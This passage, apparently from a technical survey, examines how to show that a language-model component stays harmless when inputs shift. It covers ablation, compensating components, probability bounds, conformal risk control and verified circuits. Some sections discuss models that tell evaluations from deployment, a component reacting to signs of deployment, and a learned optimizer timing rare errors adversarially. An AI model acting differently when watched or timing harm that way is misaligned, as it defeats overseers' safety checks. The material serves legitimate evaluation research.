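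Another remedy is to insert values that the model produces naturally. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave the language model Pythia-410M prompts containing 50 copies of one symbol and 150 of another, or the reverse, and measured how its preference between two answer words changed. They zeroed groups of attention heads to see how much of this change disappeared. They also replaced the heads' outputs with averages from the opposite kind of prompt to see whether the preference moved by the right amount in the right direction. A head whose removal merely disrupts the model can pass the zeroing test but should fail the replacement test. Zeroing 1 to 12 heads removed 66 to 92 percent of the change, depending on how the symbols were ordered.

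These controls mainly guard against finding influence where there is none. The opposite error is a greater risk for someone who wants to call a component harmless, because the output may stay the same only because other components compensate for its loss.

### Components that cancel or back each other up

The usual tests fail on two simple arrangements. In the counterweight from earlier, A adds 5 to a refund logit of −6 and B subtracts 5. In the other, either A or B alone adds 5 to the −6, and the two together also add only 5.

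| Probability of an unchecked refund | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 5, B subtracts 5 | 0.25% | 0.002% | 26.9% | 0.25% |
| Either A or B is enough to add 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 0.25% |

Removing both components at once doesn't reveal the influence of the pair that cancel each other out. An engineer who only removed components one at a time would miss the pair that back each other up, and would conclude that A and B are harmless in the second arrangement, although together they account for nearly all the unchecked refunds.

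Real models contain backups of this kind. *The Hydra Effect* reports that removing one attention layer increases the effect of another, so its experiments leave open which of the two is responsible for the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much models compensate for the removal of single heads, in Pythia-1B over a million tokens and in other models. The models compensated for many heads in later layers, but only partly, and removing such a head still left a small but noticeable change. In GPT-2 Small, the negative heads described earlier suppress the right name less once the heads that promote it are removed. *Copy Suppression* reports that separate backup heads, which copy names, also attend more to the right name. Both responses restore some of the model's lost preference for that name.

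Eswar and colleagues found redundancy on a larger scale. Two methods of choosing rows picked largely different sets, and zeroing either set made the models refuse. Finding one set of components that produces a behaviour therefore does not rule out others elsewhere in the model.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of what looks like compensation for a removed component was already there before the removal. In four chat models, they found one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. They then varied the strength of their intervention on these neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later directions. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the strength of the intervention, with 52 working against the neurons and 16 with them. If a component had switched on only after damage, its contribution would have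 stayed flat and then risen. On this account, removing a component also removes the opposition to it, so the measured change understates the component's influence.

The evidence covers one task and one answer word, and the team chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words about truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2 Small, three of the ten heads they could test did not fit the pattern. But it takes little effort to apply their remedy, which is to measure C's influence at several doses within its natural activation range and record the effects on downstream components.

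### Removing any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues apply a stricter standard to their pieces of a model's weights, building on the causal importance defined earlier. On a given input, removing any combination of the unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. In the table's first row, A and B would both count as important, because removing either alone changes the logit by 5. In the second row, at least one would count as important, because removing both changes the output.

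The researchers give an example of what a weaker standard would allow. Someone could invent a separate piece for every test input, built to reproduce the model's output on that input alone, and call all the other pieces unimportant there. Removing all the others together would never change the output. But the pieces would amount to a lookup table, and wouldn't show how the model works or what it does with a new input. A test that left some of the other pieces in place would detect this, because the output would change.

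The decomposition split the 67-million-parameter model into about 10,000 working components, of which an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text. Even if each of the other 9,800 is either kept or removed completely, there are about 10^2,950 combinations, too many to check. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore tried random partial removals and used gradients to search for the most damaging ones.

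Random removals raised the model's prediction loss modestly, from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27 percent of its training compute. The search did far more damage, which the team measured by KL divergence, a quantity that is zero when two models give identical probabilities. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. So removing certain sets of supposedly unimportant pieces changes the output drastically, and random sampling did not find those sets.

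The method therefore falls some way short of its own standard. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that anyone should demand perfection, because someone who searches hard enough can add up small amounts of noise from almost idle circuits in combinations that would never otherwise occur. They suggest asking which removals someone would realistically make, and on which inputs.

The combinations that matter for deployment are those that an unfamiliar input could produce by silencing some components and activating others. Nobody knows which these are. Random removals probably give results that are too optimistic, and the search probably gives results that are too pessimistic. The standard also applies to one input at a time, so passing it on P does not guarantee passing it on Q.

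### Testing the same components on other inputs

The most direct test is to hold the components fixed and change the inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* did this in the transfer tests mentioned earlier, using 32 variants of four tasks. The variants differed in complexity, wording or subject matter. The researchers found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 new prompts from its own variant and from others. A score of 1 means the model behaves as before when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and 0 means keeping the circuit works no better than ablating every component. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than sampling noise could explain.

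They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In seven pairs neither circuit worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in 43 both did.

In one task, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes that hold them, then outputs the contents of a particular box. The researchers found a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for questions about the first object on the list. It scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. An engineer who tested only the first position could have removed everything outside the circuit with little loss, but those components account for most of the model's performance on questions about the eighth object. The circuit's score fell steadily along the list, so testing the second position would have given little warning.

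Pooling the test inputs can hide such differences. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for arithmetic scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A single circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, though nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. A high score on a mixed test set therefore does not show that the model processes all the inputs in the same way, so the company should report C's influence separately for each kind of conversation.

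Components can also keep their influence on inputs that look very different. Li and colleagues selected eight heads using only strings of symbols, then zeroed them while Pythia answered questions about sixteen short written reports, such as whether more reports said an item was open than closed. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. But when the researchers changed only the order of the symbols, groups of eight heads transferred very unevenly. Scores between orderings ranged from −0.84 to 0.89 on their replacement test, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than leaving the model alone.

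### Activity and readability are not influence

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested how well one can judge a component's influence under a shift without removing it, by checking only whether it is active or whether a probe can read something from it. He trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small's activations for the two-person task and picked ten features, each of which responded strongly when a particular name was the right answer. He then removed each feature and measured how much the model's preference for the corresponding name fell.

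The average fall was 0.89 logits on familiar prompts and 0.79 when the sentences contained new places and objects. Munigety then rewrote the sentence itself, replacing "gave a pen to" with a construction like "it was John who handed a pen to". The features still responded and still separated prompts about their own name from others perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but removing them now caused a fall of only 0.42 logits. The effect dropped from 0.85 to 0.08 for the name Sid, but only from 0.92 to 0.74 for Mary. The model's overall preference for the right name fell by just 14 percent, so a general loss of confidence does not explain the change.

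Anyone monitoring these features would have seen almost no change while their influence halved. For three of the names, however, influence grew slightly when the places and objects changed. Nothing in the method determines whether influence rises or falls, so a steady reading on C is equally compatible with either.

Munigety also found that on names absent from the autoencoder's training data, three different features became the most active, none of them among the original ten. The most selective features also tended to have the least influence. Sid's feature was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when he was not, but removing it on varied prompts caused a drop of 0.34 logits. Jane's was 19 times as active, and removing it caused a drop of 1.16. This relationship is only suggestive because it comes from ten features in one small model.

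Eswar and colleagues have stronger evidence that a component's activity is a poor guide to its influence. They ranked rows of weights in Llama-3.1-8B by average activity. The ranking was almost the same with 8 text samples as with 128, with a correlation of 0.994. But zeroing the lowest-ranked 30 percent of rows raised perplexity to about 140,000, so the model could no longer predict text. A developer who dismisses a component because it is usually quiet also mistakes low activity for low influence.

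A probe can also read information perfectly at a position where changing the activations has no effect. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studied how models infer a task from examples in the prompt. A probe identified the task with 100 percent accuracy, but changing the activations at any single position never transferred the task, and transfer required changing nearly all the positions together. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the general error as using evidence that something can be decoded to justify a claim about control. It adds that removal experiments also have limits, since ablating a circuit may suppress a behaviour on the test set even though the circuit proves brittle under a shift.

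### Simplified copies of the model

Methods that study a simplified copy of a network are useful here only if the copy stays accurate on unfamiliar inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) tested whether such copies do. One kind of copy kept only the few strongest directions in the vectors that determine how much weight attention heads give each token. The copies behaved much like the original models on data similar to the training data, but they matched less closely on other data, including code in programming languages absent from training, and often performed worse than the originals.

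This is the more dangerous direction for a claim of harmlessness. The original could do things on the new inputs that the copy could not, so the simplification discarded something that mattered, and a harmful component could be in the discarded part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats as unsolved the question of whether finding no "deception circuits" in a simplified model would justify calling the original safe. Until that question is settled, a developer who finds C inactive in a simplified copy should repeat the removal in the original, on both familiar and shifted inputs.

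### Choosing the shifted inputs

Each way in which a component's influence can grow suggests a set of inputs to try.

| How influence could grow | Altered conversations | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| A rare trigger becomes common | Raise the share of each rare feature, such as case numbers, until it appears in every conversation | C's influence where the feature is present |
| A proxy separates from the goal | Include order numbers where no agent has checked the order | Influence with and without a completed check |
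| A counterweight weakens | Use new languages, formats and topics | C's influence and the suppressor's activity |
| Normalization enlarges C's share | Use sparse or odd messages that activate little else | C's length relative to the whole vector |
| New evidence favours C | Paste in 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 earlier transcripts | Influence at each stage |
| C responds to signs of deployment | Pair realistic and artificial versions of the same task | The difference within each pair |

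After further training, the company has to rerun the whole set on the new weights.

Understanding how a component works can suggest sharper tests than this. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with most weights set to zero, which makes their circuits small enough to trace by hand. One circuit decides whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. The researchers saw that the average must shrink as the text gets longer, and predicted that the model would fail to close nested lists that were long enough, a failure that testing any number of short lists would miss. The model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

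A single realistic conversation in which C adds 40 points refutes the claim that C is harmless on a shifted set, while good results only limit how common such harm could be. Suppose the company tests 600 independent conversations of each of the six altered kinds and none exceeds the threshold of one percentage point. It can then say with 95 percent confidence, for all six kinds together, that at most about 0.8 percent of conversations of each kind exceed the threshold. This limit is far weaker than the 3 in 100,000 it had for P, because the samples are smaller and all six claims must hold at once.

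The figure also applies only to conversations that the company generates in the same way. If engineers wrote the Portuguese messages themselves, the result covers Portuguese as those engineers write it, and real customers may write differently. The figure also doesn't cover combined alterations, such as a Portuguese conversation with eight pasted transcripts and a case number. Six alterations can form 63 different sets of one or more. Testing each set on 600 conversations would take 37,800 conversations, fewer than the company ran for its original test on P.

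## Carrying a probability bound from training to deployment

The refund company has 100,000 clean tests on familiar conversations, but only 600 on each altered kind. The large test is still useful under new conditions if the company can quantify how far the deployment distribution Q is from the test distribution P. A limit on how often something happens under P then gives a looser limit under Q.

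Let E be the set of conversations in which component C changes the probability of an unchecked refund by more than 1 percentage point. This set is fixed as long as the weights stay the same. P(E) is the probability that a test conversation belongs to E, and Q(E) is the probability that a deployment conversation does.

### From clean tests to a limit on P(E)

The company's limit of 3 in 100,000, or e = 0.00003, follows from the statistical rule of three. If n independent tests all come back clean, P(E) is at most about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The exact limit solves (1 − P(E))^n = 0.05. For small P(E), the left side is close to exp(−n·P(E)), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is about 3/n. Halving e takes twice as many tests, and getting far below it requires methods other than random sampling.

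The bounds below all start from P(E) ≤ e. They involve no further sampling, so the 95 percent confidence carries over to the bound on Q(E) if the company knows the distance between P and Q. If it has to estimate the distance, the estimate adds uncertainty.

### Four bounds on Q(E)

The simplest bound uses the density ratio r(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times more likely conversation x is in deployment than in testing. If r(x) is never more than B, adding up over the conversations in E gives

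Q(E) = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ B·P(x) = B·P(E) ≤ B·e.

With B = 100, Q(E) is at most 0.3 percent. When conversations about cancelled concerts rose from one in 1,000 to half of all traffic, B was 500, which gives the 1.5 percent bound found earlier. When conversations with case numbers rose from one in a million to 5 percent, B was 50,000, which gives a useless bound of 150 percent. The true P(E) in that example was one in a million, and multiplying it by 50,000 gives exactly the 5 percent of conversations in which C caused trouble. The bound was useless because 100,000 tests were too few to show that P(E) was so small.

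Total variation distance, d, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Since P(E) ≤ e, Q(E) ≤ e + d. If e is 0.003 percent and d is 5 percent, the bound on Q(E) is 5.003 percent. Almost all of that comes from d, so more testing on P hardly lowers it.

Rényi divergence limits an average of the density ratio instead of its maximum, which allows a few conversations to have very high ratios. Choose an order a above 1, and let M be the average of r(x)^a over conversations drawn from P. The divergence is D = ln(M)/(a − 1). To get a bound, write Q(E) as the average over P of r(x) times an indicator that is 1 inside E and 0 outside. Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, gives

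Q(E) ≤ M^(1/a) · P(E)^((a−1)/a) ≤ (e·exp(D))^((a−1)/a).

Mironov (2017) uses this bound in *Rényi Differential Privacy* to limit how much one person's record can change the probability of a bad outcome. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves it as an "event transfer" lemma. With order 2 and exp(D) = 100, the limit is the square root of 0.003, or about 5.5 percent. At order 2, exp(D) equals the average density ratio over deployment conversations, so knowing that this average is 100 gives a limit 18 times looser than knowing the ratio never exceeds 100.

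*Information-theoretic applications of the logarithmic probability comparison bound* (2014) points out that the Rényi bound holds with equality in one extreme case. This would happen if deployment contained only the test conversations in E, in the same proportions. Then exp(D) would be 1/P(E) at every order, and the bound would be 100 percent, which is the actual probability of E in deployment. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) notes that such bounds become trivial when the true distribution is too far from the reference. For the company, this happens once D reaches ln(1/0.00003), or about 10.4.

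Kullback-Leibler divergence, K, is the average of ln r(x) over deployment conversations. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, turn it into a bound in two steps. Recording only whether each conversation belongs to E throws information away, which can't make P and Q easier to tell apart. The divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions is therefore at most K. With q for Q(E) and p for P(E),

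q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

The second step uses the fact that q·ln q + (1 − q)·ln(1 − q) is never below −ln 2. Dropping a term that is never negative leaves q·ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ K, so

Q(E) ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/e).

With K = 1, the limit is about 16 percent. Solving the original inequality numerically gives 13.4 percent, so the simplification raises the limit only slightly. Here too, more tests would barely lower the limit, because e enters only through its logarithm. To bring it down to 1 percent, the company would have to show that P(E) is around 10^−46, even using the numerical solution.

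### How small shifts add up

Some models work alone for 1,000 steps in a session. P and Q are then distributions over whole sessions, and a session's density ratio is the product of the ratios at its steps. If the ratio at each step is at most 1.01, B is 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000. For a company that had run 100,000 clean test sessions, the limit would rise from 0.003 percent to 63 percent. With 1,047 steps, it would pass 100 percent.

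The ratio does grow that much if a supervisor stops test sessions at random, with a chance of 1 in 101 at each step, and nobody stops deployed sessions. Only about one test session in 21,000 then lasts for all 1,000 steps, so the 100,000 tests include about five full-length sessions. Every deployed session is full-length, and five clean examples are weak evidence about how such sessions will go.

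The bound is much tighter if the ratio at each step also has a lower limit. If the ratio always lies between 0.99 and 1.01, the average of its square is at most 1.0001 per step, or about 1.105 over 1,000 steps. The order-2 bound is then 0.58 percent, and the order-14 bound is 0.012 percent. For independent steps, the Rényi divergence of the whole session is the sum of the divergences at each step (*Concentrated Differential Privacy*, 2016). Mironov proves that limits on the divergence of each step also add up when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, as they do for an agent. A company that knows both limits on the ratio should add Rényi divergences rather than multiply the maximum ratios, which can exaggerate the effect of the shift by a factor of thousands.

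### Inputs that the tests never contained

Suppose 2 percent of live conversations are in Portuguese and P contained none. The density ratio for those conversations is infinite, and so are the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Rényi divergence as defined in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026). Total variation distance stays finite, but d is at least 0.02, so the bound treats C as exceeding its threshold in every Portuguese conversation.

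A better formula cannot fix this, because the test results would have been the same whether C did nothing in Portuguese or granted every refund. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same obstacle in learning, where making two sets of inputs look alike does not supply labels missing from the original data.

The company can still get a limit by adding a term for the conversations missing from training. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses a combined bound, written here as Q(E) ≤ B·e + t, where t is the largest amount by which Q(A) exceeds B·P(A) for any event A. If the ratio is at most 100 outside the Portuguese conversations, the limit is 0.3 + 2, or 2.3 percent. The company could lower t by testing in Portuguese or by passing those customers to human agents.

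If a language model generates the test conversations, it usually gives every possible text some probability above zero, so no text is strictly missing. But the ratio for an ordinary Portuguese message could then run into the billions, and the resulting limit would be far above 100 percent.

### Why the distance is hard to measure

Even where P and Q overlap, a modest B is a very strong assumption about something as complex as a conversation. Suppose conversations have 1,000 independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of the test conversations, and all become more common in deployment by the same factor. A conversation with every feature then has a density ratio equal to that factor raised to the power 1,000. If B is 100, the factor can be at most 1.0046, so no feature can appear in more than 50.3 percent of deployment conversations. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional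 Covariates* (2017) studies this problem in comparisons of treated and untreated people. It shows that in several settings, a fixed limit of this kind forces the average difference between the groups' feature means towards zero as the number of features grows.

A common way to estimate density ratios is to train a classifier to tell samples of P from samples of Q. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and its probabilities are accurate, its odds in favour of Q equal the density ratio. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that this method typically works when the distributions are close together, but is often severely inaccurate across large gaps, which the paper calls density chasms. In its simple one-dimensional example, exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly.

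Newer estimators do better on artificial data. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) reports a mean squared error of 0.72 in a test with a very large gap between distributions, where an older method's error was about 1,216. But the researchers designed those distributions to be difficult, and nobody knows the true density ratios for customer conversations, so estimates for them can't be checked the same way. Missing overlap also remains a problem. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) acknowledges that its method may perform poorly there, and suggests plotting the estimated log ratios to see whether they reach extreme values.

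Samples are also better for showing that two distributions differ than for showing that they are close. A classifier that separates P from Q proves a lower bound on d, but one that fails to separate them may have missed a real difference. Comparing only message lengths or topics also cannot show that P and Q are close, because discarding information can only make them look closer.

*EvalDetectBench* shows how large d can be. The best model that Li and colleagues tested distinguished evaluations from real use with an AUROC of 0.89. An AUROC of A implies a total variation distance of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)), or about 0.53 here. If those evaluations were a company's P and those real conversations its Q, C could exceed its threshold in more than half of deployment conversations without violating the limit e + d. The figure for a particular company could be quite different, because Li and colleagues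 assembled their deployment transcripts from public sources and doubt that the mix matches any provider's real traffic.

For an agent, there may be no fixed Q to measure before release, because its own earlier actions change the inputs it meets.

### What domain adaptation theory rules out

Domain adaptation is the study of learning from labelled examples in one distribution to perform well on another, for which the learner usually has only unlabelled inputs. One approach is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that this reweighting can greatly improve learning in one task and badly damage it in another, even when the two tasks look identical in the available data.

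A guarantee can fail even when the right answer for each input stays the same, a condition called covariate shift. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a theorem in which covariate shift holds and the divergence between training and deployment inputs is small, yet the learner's error exceeds one half with high probability. This is consistent with the bound e + d, because d covers every possible event, while the theorem's divergence measures only differences that a limited family of classifiers can detect. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* adds that, without strong prior knowledge of the task, guarantees under covariate shift require prohibitively large training samples.

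The refund company automatically meets the covariate shift assumption, since C's influence on a given conversation doesn't change while the weights stay fixed. Unlike the learners in these theorems, which never see the right answers for new inputs, the company's engineers can measure C's influence on any live conversation. If they draw 10,000 conversations at random from the first day's log and find none in E, the rule of three limits that day's Q(E) to 0.03 percent, and they don't need to estimate a distance. But they get this bound only after the day's conversations have taken place, and it applies to the next day only if traffic is similar.

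*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes algorithms that take labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, and either accept with a guarantee on the error or reject because they have detected a shift. A company could similarly keep a model out of service whenever new inputs fail the check. However, the guarantees depend on the class of functions and on the training distribution, and nobody has a simple description of either for a component of a language model.

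### Risk control under shift

Conformal methods use calibration examples with known outcomes to choose a threshold that keeps future errors below a target rate. Conformal risk control extends this to other kinds of loss. The refund company could use it to decide which refunds need human approval, so that on average at most 0.1 percent of conversations end in an unchecked refund. The basic guarantee holds for any distribution, but the calibration examples and the live conversations must come from the same one.

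Several methods relax that condition by weighting each calibration example by its density ratio. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds throughout the collection of calibration data, but it takes the ratios as given. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) can handle such a shift if the user can quantify it for reweighting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large ratios may require more calibration data and that cutting them off generally introduces bias. Its method does not yet give a finite-sample guarantee when the ratios are estimated.

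Reweighting can greatly reduce the effective number of tests. As a rule of thumb, the effective number is the actual number divided by exp(D), with D taken at order 2. If exp(D) = 100, the company's 100,000 tests would count as about 1,000. And if every test is clean, the weighted average is zero whatever the weights, so reweighting can't produce a warning.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) uses total variation distance instead of weights. If its method meets an error target with probability at least 1 − α on the original distribution, it does so with probability at least 1 − α − d on any distribution within distance d of the original. This still requires a limit on d. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) makes no claim about shift and includes results on a shifted set of images only as a stress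 test.

A developer can control the likelihood ratio instead of estimating it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a safe policy, one whose risk the developer accepts, and uses that policy's data to limit the ratio between a new policy and the safe one. The method handles changes in what the model does, but its guarantee depends on a stable distribution of contexts. If the customers change, the developer may have to recalibrate or accept a gap in the guarantee. The guarantee is also an average over contexts, so it can hold even when a small group of customers has a high failure rate.

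*Performative Risk Control* (2025) addresses the harder case in which deploying a model changes the data it receives. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) notes that guarantees for data streams under shift are usually asymptotic, meaning they hold only in the long run. Those that hold for a finite sample generally allow some deviation from the target. Long-run guarantees offer poor protection against a component that does serious harm in its first week.

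### When a rare error comes at the worst moment

Even if the company knows Q exactly, a very low error rate might still allow a learned optimizer to place an error "at a very important time", as the alignment researcher Abram Demski points out in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. Rare errors can be catastrophic if they are selected adversarially rather than at random. Demski raises this objection to treating the optimizer's harmful turn after deployment as an ordinary error on new data, which a strong enough guarantee against such errors would rule out.

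Suppose the company handles a million conversations, ten about refunds of $500,000 and the rest about refunds of $50. Its limit of 0.00003 allows 30 conversations in E. Suppose all 30 end in a wrongly paid refund. If they are a random sample, the expected loss is about $1,650. If they include the ten largest refunds, the loss is about $5 million, at the same error rate. This could happen without any planning by C, since a component that responds to large sums would have the same effect.

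Demski suggests weighting errors by their importance. The company could do this by choosing test conversations with probability proportional to the size of the refund. If 100,000 such tests show no errors, the rule of three limits the share of refund money in E to 0.003 percent. The total at stake is about $55 million, so the limit on the loss is again about $1,650, but it now holds wherever the errors fall.

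The tests would be hard to obtain. About 9,000 of them would have to concern large refunds, and at ten per million, collecting that many real ones would take some 900 million conversations. The company would probably have to simulate them, and C might behave differently in a simulation. The company would also have to know in advance which conversations are costly. A comment under Demski's post notes that even a measure based on expected utility is an average over some distribution, and the outcome could still be catastrophic in the real world. Where a single error would be unacceptable, the company needs a limit that holds for every input, however rare.

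## Proving a bound for every input in a stated region

A proof about a region does not depend on how often each input occurs. Suppose the refund company proves the region claim for component C and a region R, with the usual threshold of 1 percentage point. Then no conversation in R belongs to E, the set on which C exceeds that threshold. For any deployment distribution Q,

Q(E) ≤ Q(outside R).

The company doesn't need a density ratio or a distance between P and Q. If all live traffic stays inside R, C never exceeds the threshold, even if customers send only the most unusual input in R. The same holds whether chance, an attacker or a learned optimizer picks the input. If 2 percent of traffic falls outside R, C can exceed the threshold on at most 2 percent of traffic. Where R has a simple definition, the company can check each input against it and pass any that fall outside to a human agent.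 Further training invalidates the proof, as it does a test.

### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

The simplest method of proof is interval bound propagation. It replaces every number in the network's computation with a range certain to contain it, and computes these ranges layer by layer from input to output.

Take a toy refund model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and let R contain every case in which both lie between 0 and 0.8. The model has two neurons,

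a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and c = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5),

and its logit for an unchecked refund is −6 + 2a + 5c. Here c plays the part of component C.

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.8 and 0.8, so a lies between 0 and 0.8.
2. x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.1, so c lies between 0 and 0.1.
3. Without c, the logit lies between −6 and −4.4.
4. c adds between 0 and 0.5 to it.

While the logit stays negative, adding a fixed amount to it changes the probability most when the logit is closest to zero. The worst case is therefore a rise from −4.4 to −3.9, which takes the probability from 1.21 to 1.98 percent. A few additions are thus enough to show that c's influence is at most 0.77 percentage points for all of the infinitely many inputs in R.

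The bound is loose, because a reaches 0.8 only when x₂ is 0, and c reaches 0.1 only when both inputs are 0.8. The true maximum is 0.16 points. Splitting the region tightens the bound. If x₂ is below 0.4, c is always zero and has no influence. If x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.8, a is at most 0.4, and the same steps give a bound of 0.35 points. Verifiers, programs that search for such proofs automatically, split regions repeatedly in a procedure called branch and bound.

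The choice of region matters more than the arithmetic. If both inputs can go up to 1, the interval limit rises to 16.4 points, and the true maximum is 2.7 points. The one-point claim is then false, so no verifier could prove it. Testing on inputs that almost never exceeded 0.8 would probably not have revealed this.

### Circuits that come with a proof

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to find circuits in image networks. They offer guarantees of three kinds:

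- **Input robustness.** The researchers fix everything outside the circuit at set values, zero in their experiments. The circuit's output must then stay within a tolerance δ of the full model's output for every input in a region. The region consists of small boxes around chosen images, in which each pixel may change by up to ε.
- **Patching robustness.** The circuit processes a fixed image while the parts outside it take any values that some input in the region could give them. This removes the arbitrary choice between zeros, averages and samples that affects ordinary ablation.
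- **Minimality.** The circuit has nothing to spare, in a sense that ranges from weak (at least one component is indispensable) to strong (no smaller circuit would do).

The test for input robustness compares the full network with a copy that keeps only the circuit, giving both the same input. The verifier searches the region for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than δ, and the guarantee holds if it proves that none exists. The test for patching robustness gives the two networks different inputs and replaces the copy's activations outside the circuit with those from the full network. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, deleting each component only if the verifier can still prove the bound without it.

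| Network | Parts | Pixel change ε | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Average size, ordinary and certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
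| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Every certified circuit was robust, as the method requires, and needed only slightly more components than circuits found by ordinary discovery. Ordinary discovery took under a second, but it was a weak baseline because it checked each candidate circuit only on the three images at the centres of the boxes. In the patching tests, between 33 and 63 percent of the circuits found with zeros or averages were robust. Those figures exclude cases in which the verifier ran out of time, which made up 31 percent of cases for CIFAR-10.

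The regions are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and white. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε to 0.05 for the digits, none of the ordinary circuits were robust, and the certified ones kept an average of 28.75 of the 34 neurons, so the verifier proved only about five unnecessary.

A component outside a certified circuit is also not necessarily harmless. One of the paper's example networks computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, where ReLU is the rectified linear unit function. The two ReLU terms cancel, so a certificate for a circuit that excludes both does not limit the influence of either one alone.

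The certificate would cover single components if adding parts back to a faithful circuit could never make it unfaithful, a property called monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds for circuits that pass both robustness tests, on two conditions. The patching region must include the input region, and a single input must be able to produce any mixture of activations from different inputs. The toy refund model breaks the second condition because some inputs give a = 0.8 and others give c = 0.1, but no input gives both.

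Even when a circuit is minimal, a component outside it may be a working backup. In another example from the same paper, six parts combine to output x₂. One part computes x₂ on its own, and two others compute it jointly. The circuit made of those two is minimal because neither can be removed, but it leaves out the part that can compute x₂ alone.

To avoid these difficulties, the refund company can use the same pair of networks to compare the full model with the model minus C, and have the verifier search the region for an input on which C matters too much. This narrower check takes one query per region, and its result concerns C itself.

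### Circuits that survive edits to the dataset

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) prove a different kind of guarantee, which concerns changes to the examples used to find a circuit. Researchers usually find a circuit from a set of examples, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, and changing a few of them can change the circuit. The method runs an existing discovery algorithm 1,000 times, each time deleting each example with a fixed probability. Each run counts as one vote on whether each component belongs in the circuit. With the standard settings for images, the method includes a component if it very probably gets more than 95 percent of the votes and excludes it if it very probably gets less than 5 percent. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out of the certified circuit.

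The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose a component has 95 percent of the votes, the deletion probability is 0.6, and someone replaces one photograph. In 60 percent of runs, the deletion removes that photograph anyway, so the vote is the same as before. At worst, the other 40 percent of runs all turn against the component, which leaves it with 55 percent and still a majority. With two replaced photographs, both disappear in only 36 percent of runs, and the majority is no longer safe. In general, for a vote threshold τ and a deletion probability p, the number of edits the majority is sure to survive is

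r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

Anani and colleagues state their theorem as a guarantee, with 99.9 percent confidence, that the circuit stays the same under up to r edits, where each edit adds, removes or replaces one example. Their proof shows only that each certified component keeps its majority, which is a slightly weaker result. A component whose share fell from 95 to 55 percent would keep its majority but miss the threshold, so a new run on the edited dataset would abstain on it.

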